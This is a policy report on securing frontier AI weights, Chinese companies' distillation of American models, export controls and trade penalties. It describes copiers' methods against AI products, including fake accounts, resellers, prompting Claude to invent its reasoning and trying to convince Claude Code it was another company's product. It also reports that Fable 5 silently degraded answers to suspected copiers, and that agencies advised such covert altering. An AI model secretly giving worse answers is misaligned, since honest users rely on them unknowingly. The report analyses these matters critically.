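A developer whose model is stolen loses business, but other people bear much of the harm if the thief uses the model for hacking or weapons. The developer therefore has too little reason to pay for the best security. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows its research to improve security may fall behind one that doesn't.

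Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more," and said their security spending didn't match their warnings about AI. Rosen wants the government to help, too. She says the companies need specialist expertise and classified information about threats (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

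In 2025 Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems of security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They set out four options for AI:

- Congress could make security standards compulsory for every developer of high-risk models, with inspections and penalties. This would give the most protection and impose the highest costs.
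- Agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet a standard. Companies could avoid the rules by not selling to the government.
- The industry could certify its own members. The standards would probably be weaker, to persuade companies to join.
- Developers could regulate themselves while the government shared intelligence, tested their defenses and helped vet their staff.

The researchers judged that only the first option would defend against states. It would also address the problem of competition among American companies, since they would all have to slow down together.

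Developers could reasonably pay for SL3, which protects them from criminals and business rivals, while the government helps with the rest. Few other private companies have to defend themselves alone against a billion-dollar intelligence operation. RAND also doubted that developers could reach SL5 without help from the national security agencies. Public money would need conditions, though, or it could pay for security the companies would have bought anyway.

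In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes the most ambitious form of help, a national effort to reach the top security level.

The government has done much less than that. Its AI Action Plan gave CAISI new responsibilities, but IFP argues that the office lacks the resources to carry them out. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July 2026 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, analyzes threats to AI data centers. The draft divides responsibility among data center operators, their customers and model owners, but puts most emphasis on operators, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. A workshop agenda that NIST (2026) published the same month lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the task force's plans for SL5.

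None of this requires a developer to protect its weights from China. The 2026 defense law may eventually require it, but only of Pentagon contractors.

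## How much of China's progress comes from distilling American models

Chinese developers have trained their models on the answers of American ones, and several have apparently used false accounts to do it. This has probably helped them catch up sooner in particular skills, such as writing software with little supervision. The public evidence doesn't support the claim by some American officials that distillation is the main reason Chinese models are so close behind.

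### How to copy a model through its interface

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gave to each possible answer. For a language model, that means each possible next token. The student adjusts its weights to reduce

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

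where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. If the teacher continues "The price of oil" with "rose" 60 percent of the time, "fell" 30 percent and "was" 10 percent, the student learns all three numbers from one example.

Customers of Claude or GPT normally see only the reply, which might be "rose." The copier has to train on that text, reducing

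$$-\sum_t \log q(y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the reply and $q(y_t)$ is the probability the student would have given it. This is ordinary training on text that happens to come from a better model. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 2015 method is impossible through an API, and that "synthetic data" describes today's practice better.

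A typical project has five steps:

1. The copier writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as finding bugs in a program. Good prompts are often the hardest part to get, according to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*.
2. It sends them to the American model, often through a reseller that hides where they come from.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
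4. It trains its own model on what is left. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.
5. It has its own model attempt many new problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. This is reinforcement learning.

The American model helps little in the last step, because the model being trained has to produce the attempts itself. The American model can grade them, but Lambert says that graders are messy and that a strong model is too expensive to use as one.

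### What the student learns

A model trained on another model's answers picks up its style most easily. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of factual knowledge showed little improvement. The models had learned to sound confident and well organized. A model acquires most of its knowledge from earlier training on trillions of tokens, which a few million answers can't replace.

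A student model learns much more from written-out reasoning than from answers alone. A student that sees only that 17 × 24 is 408 learns one fact, but if it also sees that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, it can practice a method that works for other numbers. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's open models on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The model's score on a 30-problem competition mathematics test rose from eight correct answers to 15. It presumably knew the mathematics already, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length.

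American developers therefore hide this reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the reasoning, and Google later stopped showing Gemini's. Copiers have looked for ways around this. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. An explanation invented afterward may not match how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

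Lambert writes that some teacher models unexpectedly make a student model worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. Teams that publish everything about their training have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers. A developer with access to Claude therefore still has to do its own research to benefit from copying it.

### The dispute over R1

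DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of around $6 million. Many people called it a Sputnik moment, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Within days OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and Microsoft began investigating too, but neither company published the evidence.

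Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI official, described the episode differently that June. She said the company had told the government it was four to six months ahead, and that DeepSeek appeared five months later, having "figured out how to replicate the reasoning breakthrough," according to The Washington Times (2025). Replicating a breakthrough can mean either copying its results or working out the method.

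DeepSeek's technical report on R1 describes a method that needs no teacher model. The company started with V3, the general model it had released in December 2024, and trained it on problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek gave V3 no examples of reasoning and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model's accuracy on the competition test that Muennighoff's team used rose from 16 to 71 percent, and DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. To make R1, the company began with a few thousand worked examples that made the reasoning easier to read, and then used much more reinforcement learning.

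The same report contains some of the best evidence that distillation is powerful. A small model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47 percent on the mathematics test, while another trained on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning, scored 73 percent. For a small model, copying a strong one worked better and took less computing power. DeepSeek added that surpassing the teacher model would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

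When *Nature* published a revised version of the report in September 2025, DeepSeek denied having trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. V3 therefore learned something from GPT, if only by accident. That could explain why some Chinese models have identified themselves as ChatGPT, although Lambert thinks that models identifying themselves as Claude were probably trained directly on Claude's reasoning.

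OpenAI may be right that DeepSeek used answers from OpenAI's models somewhere in developing R1. DeepSeek hasn't released its training data, and its technical report could have left out embarrassing sources. But those answers are unlikely to explain the step that made R1 good at reasoning, because DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method and other teams have made it work on smaller models.

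### Sixteen million exchanges, then 45 million

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek had used disguised third-party routers to collect answers from OpenAI's models. On February 23 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges, each presumably a prompt and a reply, between Claude and three Chinese developers. SCSP, a Washington think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, says in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that a later disclosure about Alibaba raised the total to about 45 million exchanges and 49,000 accounts.

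To estimate how much text that is, Lambert guessed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table uses the same guess for all four companies.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, on Lambert's guess | Skills it was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading, answers acceptable to Chinese censors |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Coding, operating a computer, vision |
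| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | Software engineering, long tasks |

Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped build, used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. By that standard, MiniMax collected a great deal and DeepSeek very little. In Interconnects, Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a "negligible impact" on its next model and guessed that a small team had run them. But the token totals depend on the assumed length of each exchange. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected 13 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3 used.

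The data was cheap either way. Anthropic's usual list price for text from its mid-range Claude Sonnet models is $15 per million tokens, so even 325 billion tokens would cost less than $5 million.

Anthropic is better placed to identify these users than a security company that sees only a phishing email, because it could examine network addresses, payment methods and the details attached to each request. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. However, Anthropic published none of the underlying records, and it competes with all four companies.

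The counts also don't show how many answers were used to train a model. American agencies later said that MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write the company's own software. If Anthropic counted some of that work, the total for MiniMax is too high as a measure of distillation.

Such campaigns are hard to spot because each account can look like an ordinary user's. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges were spread over about 45 days and nearly 25,000 accounts, an average of roughly 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily send.

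### The White House memo

Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, made the accusation official on April 23, 2026. His memo to federal agencies described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. In it, he promised to share information with American developers, help them defend themselves and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. The Next Web notes that the memo was a policy statement and imposed no penalties.

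Kratsios wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original," according to Asia Times. They let foreign companies offer products that seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, ASIS reports. This fits CAISI's results in May, when DeepSeek V4 Pro came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a mathematics test than on a private software test. But a model prepared for well-known tests would show the same pattern even if it hadn't been trained on American models' answers.

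Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions on the companies responsible, concluded that the public record did not yet show how much any one Chinese developer relied on distillation.

### The September advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 8, 2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy of six Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

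By their account, the companies buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations," and their software switches to another route when an American developer blocks one. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among engineers, and test the answers for signs that the developer has tampered with them. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

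The agencies argue that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns "indicate" that distillation is the core of China's progress. That doesn't follow, because a company can put a lot of effort into collecting answers that are cheap and useful while still making most of its progress through its own research. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list American models and skills, but they give no account numbers, sample prompts or comparisons of a Chinese model with and without the copied data.

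The agencies also say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness," which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about the copying in April, so the Chinese government knew of the accusation by September. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation, but it found no government instruction to distill American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

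### Dates that don't fit

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The release dates contradict this.

| Models on the agencies' list | Released |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 |
| *DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 (for comparison)* | *December 2024, January 2025* |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
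| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano," names that OpenAI never used. They probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly distilled them. At most three of the 12 listed models were available before R1: GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini." None of those was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the model people suspected DeepSeek of copying in January 2025, isn't on the list.

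The agencies most likely confused several DeepSeek models with one another. DeepSeek released new versions of V3 throughout 2025 and updated R1 that May. The final version of V3.2 came out in December 2025 and could have learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the agencies did confuse the models, they may be right that DeepSeek distilled all the models on their list but wrong about when it did so and which DeepSeek models were involved. The list would then be mostly evidence about later versions, with little bearing on the original R1 that alarmed Washington.

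The agencies' claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 also has problems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 for everyone in mid-June, after the Commerce Department restricted its export. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because so much training follows the first use of copied data. This is plausible but not certain, since MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also complained in July that there was no evidence for the claims about K3.

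The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Moonshot didn't need a false account to learn from that one.

These errors suggest that the agencies assembled the advisory carelessly, which is a reason to discount its claims that outsiders can't check. But the errors don't disprove the campaigns, several of which Anthropic had described in more detail months earlier.

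### Main reason or one factor

Reuters found the same disagreement among three anonymous sources. An American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a figure for how much distillation contributed.

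The papers that Reuters found show that the practice is common and often done openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. These are small projects, and published papers can't show what goes into a company's best model.

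*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, from the Washington think tank Jamestown, draws a stronger conclusion from similar literature. It calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models and reports that some researchers, many of them at military or defense institutions, have studied how to copy models without being noticed. This is good evidence of intent, but it doesn't measure how much distillation helped.

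Developers who distill models themselves tend to rate the benefit lower. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, says that Zyphra also prefers models to human experts as a source of training data because they are much cheaper. It says the copied data mostly gives a model its start, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Lambert agrees, and thinks distillation matters less each year as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training. He thinks it helps most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. Both have an interest in the answer, since restrictions on distillation could affect their work.

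A shortage of chips makes distillation more valuable in China than elsewhere. A developer can use its own chips to generate training data, or pay an American company to do it on American chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Lambert also describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, one much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

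Judging roughly by timing, almost all of the narrowing between Chinese and American models came before the distillation campaigns could have had much effect. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. According to approximate scores that SCSP took from a chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and only three in January 2025, when R1 came out. The gap then widened during the campaigns' first year, reaching about nine points by November 2025.

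The test isn't conclusive. Chinese developers were surely training on some GPT-4 answers before late 2024, and the gap might have widened more without the later campaigns. It has since narrowed again, with K3 about five points behind Fable 5 in 2026. SCSP warns that test scores don't show how much of China's progress is its own and how much comes from distillation. Still, the timing counts against the official's claim to Reuters about why the gap narrowed.

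Chinese developers also learn a lot from one another. People in the field cited in aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* say that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and the others close the remaining gap with their own further training. If DeepSeek trained its model on answers from American models, the others benefit from those answers indirectly, along with everything DeepSeek worked out for itself.

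*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from Interconnected, a blog on Chinese technology, predicts a temporary setback if American developers stopped the copying altogether. It would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot most, because giants like ByteDance have plenty of their own data. The Zyphra developer notes that China also has enough experts to write training data by hand, though this would cost more.

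Distillation probably saves Chinese developers money and some weeks or months on each new skill that American models show first, and it saves more for companies that rely on it heavily. tilmanr and Schaeffer call its influence "plausibly significant." Nobody has published an experiment that measures its effect by training the same model with and without answers from American models.

### Espionage, theft or breach of contract

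Most distillation of American models by Chinese companies is a breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from training competing systems without permission. The three agencies write that the companies' methods violate "terms of use."

A breach-of-contract claim is hard to pursue. The reseller, not the Chinese developer, may be the one that accepted the terms, and an American court's judgment would be difficult to enforce in China. Lambert points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also left smaller developers alone for years when they did the same thing.

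As Sokhansanj concluded in a legal analysis, "theft" poorly describes copying ordinary answers, though using false accounts may be a crime. Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, but claimed only that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

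The companies bought a commercial service under false names, for their own products, and no public evidence shows that the Chinese state told them to. This isn't espionage in the usual sense. The term would fit much better if one of the military institutes Jamestown describes did the same to build a weapon.

### What defenses cost honest users

Every defense against distillation makes the product worse for some legitimate users. When a developer hides its model's reasoning, a doctor or an engineer can't check how the model reached an answer. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which copiers abused most often. A developer could make copying much harder by ending API access to its best model and offering it only in its own apps, but that would shut out the companies that build their software on the model.

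Secretly giving worse answers to suspected copiers is the most troubling defense. An honest customer who is refused can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets a subtly wrong answer may rely on it. If a developer with ten million customers wrongly suspected one in a thousand, 10,000 people would unknowingly pay for bad answers.

On June 11, 2026, Anthropic apologized after users learned that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its responses to users suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology, according to Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised all American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers.

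## Whether export controls and protection against theft can replace each other

Export controls and protection against theft can't replace each other. Chip controls can't stop a Chinese spy agency from running a stolen model for its own staff, because that takes only about a thousand chips. But they can make it hard to offer the model to tens of millions of people, and much harder to train the next one. Protection against theft can keep American weights out of Chinese hands, but it can't stop Chinese engineers with enough chips from building an equally good model. Recent reports about two Chinese developers suggest that the two work better together.

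### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's first rule on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, got around it by slowing only the data exchange. Its H800, made for China, did arithmetic as fast as the restricted H100.

In October 2023 the department began judging chips mainly by total processing performance:

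$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The new limit was 4,800, which ruled out the H800 too. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368.

The 2023 rules closed two other routes. A Chinese company needs a license for advanced chips even if its subsidiary receives them in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes this requirement as still in force in May 2026. The department also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that any factory making advanced chips for these companies would need an American license to deliver the chips.

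Policy on direct sales has since changed repeatedly. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS now considers applications for these licenses case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must have the chips tested in the United States, guard against misuse through remote access, and certify that American customers have enough chips.

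| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,832 | No license needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No license needed until April 2025; allowed under license since July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | License possible, case by case, since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Too fast for the January 2026 policy |

The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a license from anyone sending advanced chips to a data center outside China that they know will rent a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Data centers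 that already rent out more than that have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off the customer.

That limit is low. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, so 750 H100s would have needed about five months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit also applies to linked data centers combined, which makes it harder to split a large order among several sites. A Chinese company could still rent small blocks of chips from unconnected operators. These blocks would be of little use for training a large model but good enough for answering customers' questions.

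The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report what they send. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that chips sent to those countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of ending up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

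### The control on model weights

For four months, the United States also had an export control on models themselves, though the government never enforced it. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It exempted models with published weights and private models less capable than the best published one.

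At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, performing $10^{26}$ operations in 100 days would take about 34,000 H800s. Training V3 took roughly one-thirtieth as many operations, so the control applied only to the largest models.

The deadline for complying with most of the rule was May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that two days earlier, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement "in the future." The formal repeal came 18 months later, in the November 2026 rule on remote access, which removed the category for model weights from the control list.

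No general rule has replaced it. The November rule controls the chips that train and run models, but lets developers decide where to store their weights. The Commerce Department can evidently still restrict exports of a single model, since it did so with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Repealing the Diffusion Rule's license requirement for model weights probably made little difference to theft. The requirement bound developers that wanted to put their models in foreign data centers, but spies would have ignored it, and stealing trade secrets was already a crime. The security conditions that the rule attached to chip imports may have been more useful. Foreign data centers that wanted a standing approval to import American chips would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026. American developers increasingly keep copies of their weights in such data centers,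 so the rule would have made some of those copies harder to steal.

### Whether controls encourage theft

A country that can't buy advanced chips has more reason to steal what others have made with them. Mahmood told Congress that China's weaknesses in capital, talent and chips mean it "must increasingly compete through illegitimate means." The only evidence he cited for that motive was that accusations of copying have multiplied since the controls began.

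The timing is poor evidence that export controls cause theft, and in some cases it suggests they don't. Linwei Ding began uploading Google's files in May 2022, five months before the first chip rule. Chinese hackers were already very active against American targets in 2013, when China could buy any chip it wanted. American companies with plenty of chips also distill their competitors' models, as Elon Musk partly admitted about xAI.

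There is a little testimony about motives. A former Alibaba engineer described to Reuters the savings from distillation, and these would matter more to a developer that is short of chips. But this is one person's account of one company, and it does not concern hacking.

The best example is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen by reverse engineering ASML's machines. China had been buying ASML's older machines in large numbers, so it presumably would have bought the newest ones too if allowed. Its engineers might still have tried to copy them, but with much less urgency.

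Export controls also affect what is worth stealing. A shortage of chips makes training methods more valuable to a thief and model weights less valuable. The controls also create a reason to spy on the people who write them. So they probably encourage some kinds of theft, but not all.

### How many chips a thief needs

DeepSeek has published unusually good figures on the hardware needed to run a large model. Over 24 hours in February 2025, an average of about 1,814 H800 chips handled all the requests to its V3 and R1 models. The chips processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, or about 93 million output tokens per chip.

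A leading American model is probably much larger than DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, designed its next flagship with about three trillion. If a stolen American model needed ten times as much computing per token as DeepSeek's models did, one H800 chip would generate 9.3 million tokens a day.

An intelligence agency might give the model to 3,000 analysts, each with a few AI agents that together write a million tokens in a working day, for a total of three billion. About 320 H800s running around the clock could produce that many tokens in a day, but producing them in eight hours would take about 970.

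A public service with 50 million users, each receiving 5,000 tokens a day, would have to generate 250 billion tokens a day. That would take about 27,000 H800s, and more at busy times.

Training a successor takes far more computing power. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 used about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations and took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s. At the same rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 405 million chip-hours, or 169,000 H800s for 100 days. The experiments before such a run would take many more chip-hours.

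| Use of a stolen model | H800s needed |
|---|---|
| 3,000 analysts | About 1,000 |
| 50 million members of the public | About 27,000 |
| Training a successor the size of Grok 4 | About 169,000 for 100 days |

If the stolen model cost only five times as much to run as DeepSeek's, the first two figures would fall by half. Agents read much more than they write, which would raise both figures. But even large errors wouldn't change the order of the three uses or the size of the gaps between them.

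No realistic export control can keep a thousand chips from the Chinese government. Chinese companies legally bought many thousands of H800s before October 2023, and smugglers have brought in newer chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws two kilowatts, including cooling, that is about 750,000 chips.

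In theory, that is also enough to train the successor. But those chips belong to many owners, who already use them for their own models and customers. Mahmood warned that Beijing might respond to its shortage by pooling the country's chips and researchers, and said it had already taken steps in that direction by subsidizing computing in state data centers. A pooled project could use stolen weights and methods far better than any one Chinese company could now. It would also leave the other companies without chips, so Beijing would have to believe that a single model justified doing so.

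Some of the most dangerous uses of a stolen model need few chips. A few hundred specialists could use one to look for flaws in American software or help design weapons. BIS seems aware of this, since its November rule lists "coordinated cyber-espionage" and "algorithmic theft" among the things that AI trained or run on rented chips could help China do. The rule may slow the training of new Chinese models for such work, but it would do little about a stolen model, because an agency would be unlikely to run one in a rented foreign data center where the owner might notice.

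### How copying gets around the controls

If China stole the weights of a model trained on restricted chips, it would get the benefit of that computation without importing any of the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the 405 million chip-hours in the example above would cost about $810 million.

Distillation transfers much less computing, even when it transfers a lot of text. Alibaba's exchanges with Claude came to perhaps 720 billion tokens at most. Generating them at 9.3 million tokens per chip per day would take about 78,000 chip-days, less than half a percent of what training the successor would take. Alibaba mainly gained the benefit of what Claude had already learned.

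Anthropic argues that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are. It says people see a good Chinese model and conclude that clever engineers can do without the best chips, when the model depends "in significant part" on American models. This is a fair warning about how to read test scores, but it assumes that distillation contributed a lot, which nobody has measured.

Anthropic is only partly right that restricting chips also limits copying. It says that distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips, but collecting the answers takes ordinary computers and an internet connection. Training a model the size of V3 on all 720 billion tokens would take less than three days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek had in 2024. Anthropic's argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, which the copier has to run on its own chips. Chip controls therefore do little to stop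 a company from copying answers, but they limit how far it can improve on them.

The best evidence that the two kinds of protection reinforce each other is a Reuters report of November 26, 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. One person familiar with the matter said American developers' increasingly effective defenses against distillation had helped delay it. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new limits on rented computing could push the release into 2027.

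Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months, and it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad. KIberblick relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to Kimi K3's development. If each new Kimi model were still as close to the American frontier at release, doubling the interval would make Moonshot's newest model three months older on average than it is now. Each release would probably also be further behind the frontier.

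All of this comes from unnamed people, and a company with a late product has a reason to blame Washington. Both developers are also adapting. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like a model three or four times as large. Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Defenses against copying are therefore only as strong as those of the least careful American developer with a good enough model, just as chip controls are only as strong as enforcement in the laxest country.

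### Trade penalties for copying

Several American officials and legislators want to penalize companies that copy American AI. But the US government imposed few penalties in 2026, and it seems to have held back mainly for diplomatic reasons.

The strongest tool is the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. American suppliers need a license to sell anything covered by export rules to a listed company, and they often can't get one. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, relayed a Reuters report in June that the administration had held off to avoid angering Beijing. The government has also publicly accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, so a listing wouldn't necessarily have been a penalty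 for distillation.

The White House memo on distillation in April imposed no penalties, and Axios noted that even the accusation could complicate Trump's trip to Beijing in May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee was more willing to act and passed its bill against copying, also in April.

The clearest penalty for theft came in October, when the State Department sanctioned Linwei Ding's company and four other Chinese entities. In November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips to users without permission, but didn't say they had done so. The New York Times had reported that one of the seven, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips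 in a Malaysian data center for Alibaba.

Blacklisting DeepSeek would hurt it less than it might seem, because the company already needs a license for advanced chips. It would matter most if DeepSeek might otherwise be able to buy H200s under the January policy. The more chips the United States is willing to sell, the more it can threaten to withhold, but the chips it sells also make stolen models useful. Blacklisting also does little to stop a company that buys access to Claude through resellers.

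China can also retaliate. In June the United States expanded a separate list of companies it associates with the Chinese military. China responded by barring exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Days earlier, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian had complained that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security," according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

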